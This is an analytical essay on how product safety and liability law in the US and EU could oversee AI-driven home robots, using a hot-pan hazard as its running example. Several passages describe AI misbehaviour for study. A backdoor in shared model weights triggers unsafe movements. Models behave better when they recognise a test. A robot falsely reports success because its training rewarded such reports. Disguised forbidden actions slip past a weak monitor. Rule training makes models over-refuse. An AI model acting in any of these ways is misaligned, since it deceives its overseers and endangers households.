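Traffic law also gives investigators a clear standard. A car must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped, so anyone with a video can tell whether it did. No law specifies how far from the edge of a worktop a robot must leave a pan, or which tables are too low to put it on. The CPSC and the maker would have to agree on what the robot should do before the CPSC could test whether an update had corrected its behaviour.

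## Who answers when the model comes from another company

Waymo writes the software that drives its cars, so NHTSA knows which company to question when a fix fails. A home robot's maker may license its foundation model from a developer that has never built a robot, and run it in a third company's data centre. If the model causes the robot to put hot pans within a toddler's reach, several companies could correct the problem, but the law doesn't require all of them to do so.

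### Who has safety duties

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act puts its main duties on anyone who makes or imports a consumer product, and lighter ones on distributors and retailers. Under EU law, a company that has someone else make a product and sells it under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. The table's last column covers the EU's new compensation rules.

| Role | US safety duties | EU safety duties | Liable under the EU's new compensation rules? |
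|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model developer | Unsettled | Some, under the AI Act; full duties if it sells a safety component separately | Yes, if the model made the robot defective |
| Cloud host | Probably none | Mainly cybersecurity | Probably not, if it only rents out computers |
| Teleoperation service | Probably none, unless the robot maker runs it | The same | Possibly, for faults in the software |
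| Importer | Yes, as a manufacturer | Yes | Yes, if the maker is outside the EU |
| Retailer | Must report hazards | Must stop selling unsafe robots | Only if it can't name its supplier or a liable company in the EU |
| Owner | None | None | No, but a careless owner may recover less |

The model developer's legal responsibility is the hardest to determine. In Europe, Nannini and colleagues explain, when an AI agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model's provider and the provider of the finished system have separate duties. The AI Act requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model up-to-date information about its capabilities and limits. If the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, its provider must normally also report serious incidents. A large language model in the cloud may pass that threshold, but a small movement model on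 the robot almost certainly won't. A model that outputs only movements may not count as general-purpose.

Teleoperation adds another party who may be liable. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an American association for claims and litigation professionals, estimates that NEO is 60% to 70% autonomous and that a teleoperator in a virtual-reality headset does the rest. Stewart thinks failure to warn buyers about such limits may be the easiest claim to bring now. If a teleoperator carelessly spills boiling water, the robot itself may not be defective. American employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the injured person could sue the teleoperator's employer, which might be a contractor rather than the robot maker.

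### One hazard in three brands

Suppose three robot brands adapt the same foundation model and all install a new version on the same day. With this version, a robot misplaces a hot pan once in 100,000 tasks. Each robot does 20 tasks a day, and each brand notices every mistake its robots make.

| Brand | Robots | Misplaced pans | Time for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 2 a day | 1.5 days |
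| B | 3,000 | About 4 a week | 5 days |
| C | 500 | About 3 a month | 30 days |

Brand A will probably find the problem first. In the United States, it must file a Section 15(b) report about its own robots, and it can return them to the previous version of the model the same day. If the other two brands keep the new version for four more weeks, their robots will leave about 20 more pans within reach.

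Brands B and C don't have to report until they have enough information about their own robots. A warning from Brand A or the developer would probably be enough to require them to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that their robots share the fault, because each brand has trained the model further for its own hardware. To find out, they would need to test their robots with the full worktop and the low table. If all three brands' robots fail, the fault is probably in the shared model. If only Brand A's fail, its own training or hardware is the more likely cause.

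No US safety statute seems to require Brand A to warn its competitors, or even the model's developer. The CPSC would know about the hazard, but confidentiality rules limit what it can tell the other brands. The developer is best placed to warn them because it knows who its customers are. Under the Restatement of Torts, a seller may have a duty to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers after the sale, if it can identify them and reach them effectively. To hold the developer to that duty, a court would have to accept that the model is a product or apply ordinary negligence law instead.

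EU law comes a little closer to requiring a warning. The developer's duty to keep its information up to date arguably includes telling all three brands about a known tendency to misplace hot pans. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a security vulnerability in a component to tell the company that makes or maintains the component. Like the Act's reporting duty, this duty doesn't cover mistakes in a model's training.

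Robot makers could fill most of this gap with contracts that require the model's developer to warn every customer within a day of confirming a hazard and to keep the previous version of the model available for rollback.

It is unclear who could order the developer to change the model. The CPSC can order a product's manufacturer, distributors and retailers to provide a remedy, but the developer may be none of these. The agency would probably have to negotiate with each robot brand separately. If the developer had already retired the old version of the model, the brands might have to disable cooking on their robots until a corrected version was ready.

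National authorities in the EU would also act mainly through the robot makers. The European Commission can act more directly under Article 93 of the AI Act by asking the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But this power is meant for breaches of the Act's rules on such models and for risks much larger in scale than individual household accidents.

The developer could correct all 13,500 robots with one new version of the model, but it might also change the model's behaviour for customers who never had the problem. Sharing a model also spreads deliberate sabotage. Gong and colleagues describe how a backdoor (hidden behaviour an attacker can trigger) may start in a model's weights and lead to unsafe movements in robots that use it.

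### The Takata comparison

Takata supplied airbag inflators to many carmakers. Heat and humidity could degrade the propellant until an inflator burst and threw metal fragments at people in the car. Honda began recalling cars in November 2008, but several other carmakers didn't follow until April 2013. The US recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags.

If a defective part is in vehicles from more than one manufacturer, NHTSA's rules require the parts maker to file a report about the part and each vehicle manufacturer to file one about its vehicles. In 2015, NHTSA also took charge of coordinating the Takata recalls and set priorities among the affected cars because there weren't enough replacement inflators.

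A corrected model is much easier to supply than millions of inflators, since the developer can copy it immediately. Finding out which products are dangerous may be harder, because a model's weights may be dangerous only in some robots, while a bursting inflator is dangerous in any car. Each robot maker would therefore still have to test its own product. Even so, the CPSC could benefit from a rule like NHTSA's. If a model developer had to report a confirmed hazard once and list the brands using the model, the agency could contact Brand C within days instead of waiting for one of its 500 robots to misplace a pan.

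### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 sets out who must compensate people injured by defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that guides written before a recent correction give the date as 9 December.

An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not damage to the defective robot itself.

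The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive also treats a digital service as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the service is within the manufacturer's control. One of its examples is a voice assistant that controls other products, which closely resembles the cloud model that interprets a robot owner's requests.

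Suppose one of Brand B's robots burns a child in Germany because of a fault in the shared model. The parents can claim the full amount from the model developer or from Brand B, even though Brand B bought the model from someone else. The company that pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other.

Unlike Brand B, the developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect was due to the robot's design or to Brand B's instructions. It might argue that any sensible robot maker would have added a separate check on hot pans. That argument would be weaker if all three brands' robots made the same mistake, and weaker still if the developer had advertised the model as safe for kitchens.

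If Brand B had instead used a free, open-source model that a developer released outside any commercial activity, only Brand B would be liable. A robot maker can also agree with a small software company not to try to recover money from it. Neither arrangement reduces what the child's parents can claim from Brand B.

Many popular humanoids come from companies outside the EU. A person injured by one of these robots can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU, as well as the maker. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the robots may be liable. A retailer becomes liable if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the retailer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

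### Updates under the directive

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by proving that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. Under the new directive, this defence doesn't work for defects caused by software, updates or connected services that are still within the manufacturer's control. A robot maker that can send updates, or have another company send them, still controls the robot.

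The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. But a manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect is new if it results from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The preamble mainly discusses security flaws. The article is broad enough to cover a missing correction for misplaced pans, though courts will have to decide. A family that negligently fails to install an available update may receive less compensation.

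A manufacturer also can't avoid liability just because its robot continues to learn. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect in the robot, such as weak security, helped cause the injury.

In most member states, companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a robot that receives updates, the relevant period includes the whole time the robot remains within the manufacturer's control. Brand C might say it had no access to Brand A's confidential logs, but that argument would probably fail because Brand C could have found the fault by testing its own robot beside a low table.

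Robots sold before 9 December 2026 normally stay under the old law. However, the new directive's preamble says that a product substantially modified by an update, or by an AI system's continued learning, should count as newly supplied when the change happens. An owner could therefore argue that replacing an older robot's base model brings the robot under the new directive and restarts the ten-year period for bringing claims.

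### Proving that the model was at fault

Parents suing over a burn usually can't see the robot's logs. Once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court must order the companies they are suing to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the companies to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the logs contain a million lines of joint readings.

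The duty applies only to evidence that a defendant has at its disposal. If the parents sue only Brand B and the developer holds the cloud model's records, the parents may have to rely on national rules to get those records, so suing both companies would be safer.

A court must presume that the robot was defective if any of these applies:

- The company failed to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
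- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A missing log can count as a breach of a safety requirement if the law required the robot to keep one. Keeping few records is therefore much riskier in Europe than in the United States. But the EU's logging rule for machinery may not cover the model that decides where the robot puts a pan.

If none of those conditions applies but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need to show only that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely. The directive names machine learning as a source of such complexity, and the parents don't have to explain how the model works. Companies can rebut all of these presumptions.

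Evidence from other robots could help too. The preamble says courts should be able to treat a product as defective when it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Robots of the same brand running the same weights seem to fit this description easily. It is less clear whether a ruling against Brand A would help someone suing Brand B, though the ruling would be useful evidence against the developer whose model both brands use.

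Businesses worry about how courts will apply these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them. The request is reasonable, since nobody yet knows how much difficulty is "excessive". But without the presumptions, a company could often win because only it understands its robot.

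### Which member states are ready

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably miss the deadline. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith found that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps. The other five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had shown no public progress.

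Germany's parliament passed the new law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the first court decisions to show when a software error leads to compensation in practice.

If a country is late in writing the EU directive into national law, its older liability rules continue to apply. Someone injured there normally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. A family in Spain might therefore lack the new presumptions in a case that a German family could win. National laws also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the presumption for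 complex cases easier to use.

The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive such rules. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm caused by highly autonomous robots requires new liability frameworks.

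If a home robot burns a child, the new Product Liability Directive already settles most questions about who pays. Its larger gaps are mistakes by a human teleoperator and harms it doesn't compensate on their own, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. National law will continue to govern both.

### AI software in American courts

A robot is plainly a product in American liability law, and a claim against its maker doesn't depend on whether the model is also a product. In August 2025, for example, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla contested the verdict.

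Whether the model counts as a product matters more when someone sues its developer. US courts have traditionally applied product liability to tangible goods, and have often treated software as a service or as information. The most prominent recent exception is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and other courts don't have to follow it.

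Robot cases may be easier than chatbot cases on this point, because a command that moves an arm into a child is harder to describe as the expression of an idea. The developer could still rely on the rules for component suppliers. Under the Restatement, a supplier is liable if its component is itself defective, or if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. A developer whose engineers helped train the robot for kitchen work is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only sold access to a general model.

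Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though claimants still have to prove their case.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. It does not appear to have become law, so liability still depends mainly on state law and the facts of each case.

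Winning a case against the robot maker does little for an injured family if the maker can't pay. CLM warns that product liability insurance may not account for a device that changes its behaviour after sale, while most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. The family may then need to sue the model developer because it is the only company in the supply chain with enough money.

### State laws on frontier models

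California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A robot's cloud language model might qualify, but the smaller model that controls its arms almost certainly wouldn't.

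Two of the law's four types of incident can involve an injury to just one person. One is unauthorised access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The other is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The third type concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The fourth concerns models that deceive their developers in ways that increase such risks.

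If a robot leaves a hot pan on a low table and a toddler gets burned, that would probably not qualify as a reportable "loss of control". The model has made a mistake in carrying out an instruction, but its developer and the robot's owner can still stop or correct it. The case for reporting would be stronger if a frontier model kept moving the robot's arm after the owner told it to stop, and broke someone's wrist. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute even that example.

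New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, so it probably won't cover most injuries caused by a single robot either. Neither law replaces a report to the CPSC or requires a developer to warn every company that uses its model.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

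The US government has shown that it can force a developer to withdraw a model within days. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind its testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

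This was different from a safety recall. Export controls serve national security and foreign policy, and officials can use them without finding that a consumer product is defective. In a recall, consumers normally get an explanation of the hazard and a remedy, but export controls give a model's users no right to either.

The CPSC couldn't simply use export controls to deal with misplaced pans. Another department administers them, and using them against a household hazard would stretch their purpose. They are also imprecise, because withdrawing a shared model affects every customer, including those whose robots never work near a hob.

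Robot makers should still prepare for the sudden withdrawal of a model. If a robot loses its cloud model while carrying a pan of boiling water, it needs enough onboard control to put the pan somewhere safe. The preamble to the EU's Product Liability Directive says that a product that fails to stay safe when it loses its internet connection could be defective. A court could reasonably expect a robot to stay safe when it loses its model, too, even if its connection still works.

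## Whether product safety law can oversee alignment

Product safety law can oversee at least part of alignment. When a regulator makes a company repair a robot that leaves hot pans near toddlers, the regulator is correcting an AI system that did something nobody wanted. How much the law can oversee depends on which kinds of bad behaviour regulators learn about, and on whether a repair changes more than the behaviour that prompted it.

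### The case for product safety law

Product safety law already provides a version of each thing needed to oversee an AI system: someone to notice bad behaviour, a duty to disclose it, the power to correct or stop the system, and a penalty for hiding the problem.

| What oversight needs | United States | European Union | Weak point for home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who notices | Owners, hospital data and the maker's own logs | Owners and makers, with monitoring plans for high-risk AI | The model that chooses the robot's actions may need no monitoring plan |
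| A duty to disclose | Section 15(b) report, even before an injury | Reports of serious accidents and of risky machines | Other makers rarely see the reports |
| Power to correct or stop | The CPSC or a court can order a remedy | National authorities can order a recall | An outside model developer may be beyond the regulator's reach |
| A penalty for hiding it | Up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations | National fines, and courts presume a defect if a company withholds evidence | A company that records little has little to hide |

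The Consumer Product Safety Act imposes these duties whether or not a company wants oversight, whereas a developer can rewrite its own safety policy. The Act also covers robots with small models, while California's SB 53 covers only models trained with far more computation than a robot's movement model is likely to use.

Regulators also don't have to agree on why a model misbehaves. Researchers could disagree about whether a robot misplaces pans because it doesn't understand heat, because its training rewarded a clear hob, or because it copied careless people. The CPSC can call a garage fan defective without knowing why it fails, and it could treat the robot the same way.

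### Harms that injure nobody

The CPSC limits itself to physical injury, so a robot could act against its owner's interests for years without the agency getting involved. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can watch people and infer their preferences in ways that a fixed camera or microphone can't. They also worry that a trusted robot could repeat its developer's propaganda. A robot might also learn that its owner buys more add-on services when lonely, and start suggesting them in the evenings.

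The best reply is that other laws deal with these harms. Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, says "mature frameworks" for connected toys already exist, including the federal rules on children's online privacy. Ingold is less sure how those rules would work with a robot. They require a parent's verifiable consent before a company passively collects data from a child under 13, but an always-on robot can't reliably tell a child's face from an adult's. Illinois also requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, but its legislators had apps and kiosks in mind rather than a home robot that encounters every visitor.

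The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques. But under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the ban is not among them. Read literally, the amended text could exempt AI with a safety role in a robot from a ban that applies to an ordinary chatbot. Legislators probably didn't intend that, and the ban should still cover the robot's conversational model if it counts as a separate system.

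Dividing the work among agencies is reasonable, but it can leave each agency with only part of the evidence. Suppose a model tends to give in when people insist. In one home it gives a jealous husband a recording of his wife's phone call, and in another it lifts a child who keeps asking to be picked up. A privacy regulator may hear about the recording and the CPSC about the child, and neither would have much reason to suspect that the two incidents had the same cause.

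### Rare and severe failures

Regulators can deal with the hot-pan fault because it happens often and usually does no harm. After the bad update, the fleet misplaces about two pans a day, so the maker can find the pattern before many children get hurt. If a fault appears in every robot at once, the maker gets no such warning. For example, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players worked normally on every date until 31 December 2008, when they froze because their software mishandled the last day of a leap year.

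A frozen music player is only annoying, but if 10,000 humanoids dropped what they were holding at the same moment, and one in 100 was holding something hot or sharp, there would be 100 dangerous accidents before anyone could send an update.

Defenders of product safety law can answer that it doesn't require regulators to wait for injuries. The CPSC considers how severe an injury could be as well as how likely it is, and Cruise recalled its taxis over a type of crash it expected at most once in 10 million miles. Makers can also limit the damage from failures they haven't predicted. As Perlo and colleagues note, a robot's battery, processor and range of motion restrict what it can do, and designers can add limits on force and speed.

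Making robots soft and weak works better as a safeguard for one robot than for a whole fleet. A soft, weak robot can't easily break someone's arm, but it can leave a hob on, and 10,000 of them could do so on the same night. Governments require approval before sale for aircraft and medicines, where a single mistake can kill many people. The United States requires no such approval for home robots, and the EU requires an outside assessment only for some of them.

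### Fixing the behaviour but not its cause

If regulators don't need to know why a model misbehaves, they may also accept a repair that leaves the cause in place. A CPSC corrective action plan has to describe the cause of a hazard only if the company knows it. For example, a maker could train its robot never to put a hot pan on a low table, but if the robot did so because its training rewarded a clear hob above everything else, it might start putting pans on chairs instead.

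Qin and colleagues found some evidence that models don't always learn the specific rule they are taught. They taught three small language models what not to do, then tested them on new cases. The models mostly became more cautious in general. In the most successful case, the model broke the fewest rules but also refused the most actions it should have allowed. Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, behaved well with or without the rule, so teaching it made no measurable difference. The study used only 14 scenarios and no robots, so it can't show how a retrained humanoid would behave in a kitchen.

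A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for a repair that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as a separate check that stops the robot from moving any recently heated pan. Qin and colleagues also tested checks of this kind, using 32 disguised attempts to get forbidden actions past a software monitor. A monitor that looked only at each action's name let 75% of them through, while one that traced what the action did let none through. Tracing which files a program changes is much easier than predicting everything that could follow from putting a pan down, but the maker can at least write a reliable rule for known hazards.

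Sometimes the lasting cause will produce a series of faults that seem unrelated. After a second or third recall involving the same foundation model, the CPSC could seek a consent order requiring the maker to look for a common cause. That would be slow, and each new version of the problem might hurt someone. It is still better than treating every recall as a separate accident, which is a risk when the notices describe hazards and hardware but not the model.

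### Good behaviour under test

Recent studies have found that leading language models can often recognise a test, and that some behave better when they do. Test results can also be misleading when a robot doesn't recognise the test. Perlo and colleagues describe a "reality gap" between the simulations in which developers train robots and the places where people use them. In Alt's experiments, models chose dangerous actions much more often when controlling a simulated arm than when answering questions in chat.

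Passing a test also doesn't prove which model was tested. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 24 questions about what an AI agent should be allowed to do, and both answered all 24 the same way. A regulator using those questions could not have detected that a maker had secretly replaced one model with the other. A larger set might distinguish them, but no fixed set covers all behaviour.

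Product safety law has an advantage over testing alone in overseeing alignment, because the maker's duties continue while people use the robot. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Monitoring in homes can expose the same kind of difference in a robot's behavior. If a model behaved well whenever it expected someone to review the footage, and the maker reviewed a random sample from every home, the model would have to behave well nearly all the time.

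That only works if the records come from a source other than the model. A robot that misplaces a pan may report that it put the pan away safely, either because it is mistaken or, more worryingly, because its training rewarded reports of success. The maker should therefore compare the model's account with camera images and joint readings that the model can't edit. This would still leave a gap for offline robots and for homes where owners refuse to share images.

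### One update channel into every home

Over-the-air updates let a maker correct thousands of robots in a day, but they also let one mistake reach all of them. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, so people had to repair them by hand. Robots would also need repair by hand if an update broke their network connection, because the maker couldn't send them an update to reverse the change.

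An intruder could do more damage deliberately. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The updates carried a valid digital signature because the hackers had altered the software before the company signed it. A robot that accepts only signed updates would also install an update altered this way.

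An attacker may not need the update channel if many robots share a model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, explains that weaknesses in widely used vision models carry over to the systems developers build on them.

A company can also use updates to hide a defect. Perlo and colleagues mention that Chinese officials introduced new rules on over-the-air updates to autonomous vehicles partly for this reason. If a maker quietly replaces a dangerous model and deletes the old one, an investigator may have no way to reproduce an earlier accident.

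Governments can also misuse the update channel. Perlo and colleagues warn that officials or company insiders could use robots' sensors to watch people around the clock. An authority with the power to order any update could use a safety law for surveillance. The law should therefore let it order only repairs and restrictions, and should require a public record of each order.

Removing the update channel would be worse, because ordinary recalls correct only about 6% of the products already in people's homes. Even if owners of expensive robots responded much more often, thousands of faulty machines could remain in use. The maker can make the channel safer by requiring two people with separate keys to approve each release, sending it to a few hundred homes first, and keeping limits on force and speed where no update can change them. The robot should also keep its previous software so that an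 owner can restore it offline.

Sending updates slowly can conflict with correcting hazards quickly. One solution is to let makers roll back to a tested version or turn off a dangerous skill across the whole fleet at once, but require them to release new models and skills in stages.

### Proposals for reform

Researchers and policy writers have proposed several ways to fill the gaps in existing law. None would fill every gap, and some would be much more expensive than others.

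| Proposal | Gap it would close | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification before sale | Severe failures that nobody should wait to observe | New tests and laboratories, and slower releases | The certificate may be out of date after the next update |
| Risk tiers and incident reports | Near misses and non-physical harms that no single agency sees | Staff to write, read and check reports | Arbitrary boundaries, and too many reports |
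| Deployment reports and duties for suppliers | Unknown numbers of robots, and model developers with few duties | Regular data collection | Companies can manipulate the figures |
| A persistent identity for each robot | Robots that keep learning after sale | A permission monitor in every robot | Nobody has shown that it works over a robot's whole life |

**Certification.** Perlo and colleagues want robots to pass safety evaluations before the public can use them. Each robot would have a document explaining how its developer trained it, how it performed on safety tests, and where it should operate. Regulators could restrict the robot to those settings and audit its maker. The requirements would vary with the risk, so a toy would face different tests from a driverless limousine.

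This is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses a rare and severe failure before the first sale, but it is also the hardest to put into practice. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things such as materials and locks, to evaluate these robots. They suggest a national laboratory, perhaps within a government's AI safety institute, or private testers. Either would need reliable tests, and few exist. A certificate for one version of a model would also be much less useful after the first update unless there were an advance plan for changes, like those the FDA approves for medical devices.

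They also want robots to carry a "black box" that keeps the sensor data, and if possible the model's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. This would help investigators and cost far less than certification. The researchers acknowledge that it would also give thieves another store of private video to target.

Ingold divides home devices into four risk tiers. Smart speakers and fixed cameras are in the lowest, robot vacuum cleaners in the second, robots with arms in the third, and humanoids that care for children, patients or older people in the highest. A general-purpose robot could easily move between the top two. A family might buy one to fold towels and then ask it to watch the baby, without modifying it. The maker would have to meet the highest tier's requirements from the start or block care tasks.

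Ingold's reporting system would cover injuries, near misses, privacy violations, cyberattacks and unexpected autonomous behaviour. One agency could then connect the recording given to a jealous husband with the child whom the robot lifted. But "unexpected" is hard to define for a model whose behaviour nobody fully specified. If the 10,000 robots in the hot-pan example did something unexpected in 1% of their tasks, their maker would file 2,000 reports a day. If the rule covered only injuries and near misses that could have caused a serious injury, the misplaced pans would produce about two reports a day, few enough for an agency to read.

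Ingold would also reward companies that comply with safety frameworks by holding them liable only if an injured person proves negligence. Other companies would be liable regardless of fault. This would give makers a good reason to comply, but it could leave some injured people worse off, because many US states and the EU already hold makers liable for certain defects without proof of negligence. Ingold also suggests a lead agency or a national robotics safety board, which would help without weakening injured people's claims.

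**Deployment reports and duties for suppliers.** Liu argues that "governance lag", the delay between a change in how people use robots and an effective response from public institutions, is the main danger, rather than job losses. Most of the paper's examples and indicators still concern labour markets and economic concentration, but the same delay can affect product safety. The proposed reports would list the robot's model version, its supplier, where it operates, what tasks it does and for how many hours. The CPSC could use those figures to calculate accident rates, which it can't do from hospital records. Reports on home robots should give only the region, because a list of addresses with camera-equipped robots would itself be a privacy hazard.

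Liu also wants certain figures to trigger a response automatically. In one example, officials would review a warehouse if its robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. A similar rule for safety could require a review whenever the rate of near misses doubled after an update. The hot-pan update, which raised the rate tenfold, would trigger a review, but only if the maker counted near misses honestly. Liu accepts that companies may manipulate such figures and recommends outside checks, with lighter requirements for small trials.

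Liu's measure of delay is less convincing because it counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response. By that standard, the delay over Tesla's Autopilot would have ended when an investigation opened, years before drivers received any new safeguards. For product safety, it would make more sense to measure the delay until the repair reaches people's homes.

The proposal's most useful idea for robots is that responsibility should follow control, so the model's supplier would have its own duties. The AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But this requirement no longer applies directly to machinery. It also isn't on the list of provisions that the European Commission must carry over, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published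 Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Adding it to machinery law would be a fairly small change and would help robot makers investigate faults in models they didn't build.

Qin and colleagues propose identifying a robot that learns in the home by a short digital fingerprint, computed from the written record of what the robot may do. Ordinary learning would not change the fingerprint, but each signed expansion of the robot's permissions would add a new one to a public log. After an accident, an investigator could prove what the robot was permitted to do at the time.

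The fingerprint would also stay the same if an update made the robot ten times more likely to misplace a pan, because its permissions wouldn't have changed. Qin and colleagues recognise that someone who has to sign too many requests will stop reading them, and suggest a lighter process for routine changes. They know of no robot that has spent its whole working life under such a system.

### The case against new rules

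The strongest opposition in the United States comes from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which would probably have to write the rules. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, says the agency has "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over physical hazards in toys, including those with AI, and cites a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025 as evidence that it uses its powers. He promises to intervene where evidence shows that intervention would meaningfully improve safety. In *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*, delivered at a hearing on the agency's priorities, he criticised earlier "misguided attempts to regulate consumer choice".

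Industry would also prefer to write its own standards. Burnstein (2026), the president of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American robotics trade body, told a House subcommittee that government could be the "convener and facilitator of industry self-governance efforts". He admitted that standards for older, fixed robots "do not necessarily work well in the era of AI-powered robots", particularly as robots move closer to people and into homes. He and the reformers agree that the standards need improving, but disagree mainly about who should set them and whether companies should have to follow them.

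Companies have some reason to regulate themselves. Perlo and colleagues accept that a reputation for safety could become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple, though they expect competition to push companies towards faster releases. Buyers can reward safety only if they can see it. A parent comparing two robots in a shop can't tell that one misplaces a hot pan ten times as often as the other, so market pressure would work better if makers had to publish comparable safety figures.

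European companies have focused on the cost of overlapping laws. Before legislators took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, Hartmut Rauen of the German machinery association VDMA asked them to prevent "burdensome double regulation", according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. After legislators agreed to the change, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) declared the score "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", referring to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. It estimated that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year.

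A fixed cost of €600,000 adds €60 per robot for a company that sells 10,000 robots, but €6,000 per robot for a start-up that sells 100, which could decide whether the start-up's product reaches the market. This is a good argument against requiring companies to prove the same thing twice, but not against requiring the proof itself.

The European Trade Union Confederation fears that the second assessment has been removed before its replacement is ready. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, it describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. It argues that voluntary use of technical standards until 2028 "cannot replace the law", and wants the Commission to act well before that deadline. Families are in a weaker position than the forklift driver because they have no equivalent of a union to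 represent them.

The size of the saving and the danger depends on how many products the rules would have covered. The British government thinks relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy. If so, most makers would not have faced the double assessment, and most robots would have gone without the extra safeguards anyway. The government also asked for evidence on how AI affects product safety more generally, in a consultation that closed in June 2026.

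The best argument against detailed new rules is that nobody yet has good data on how home robots injure people. Rules written now could make companies spend money testing for the wrong hazards and delay robots that would help disabled people live at home. Feldman's demand for evidence is reasonable on this point. He also says that the CPSC has found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children, but the agency's hospital data could easily miss a product in only 10,000 homes.

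A requirement to report injuries and serious near misses would produce the evidence Feldman asks for without regulating how robots are built. The CPSC may already be able to impose this requirement by general order under the Consumer Product Safety Act, without new powers from Congress.
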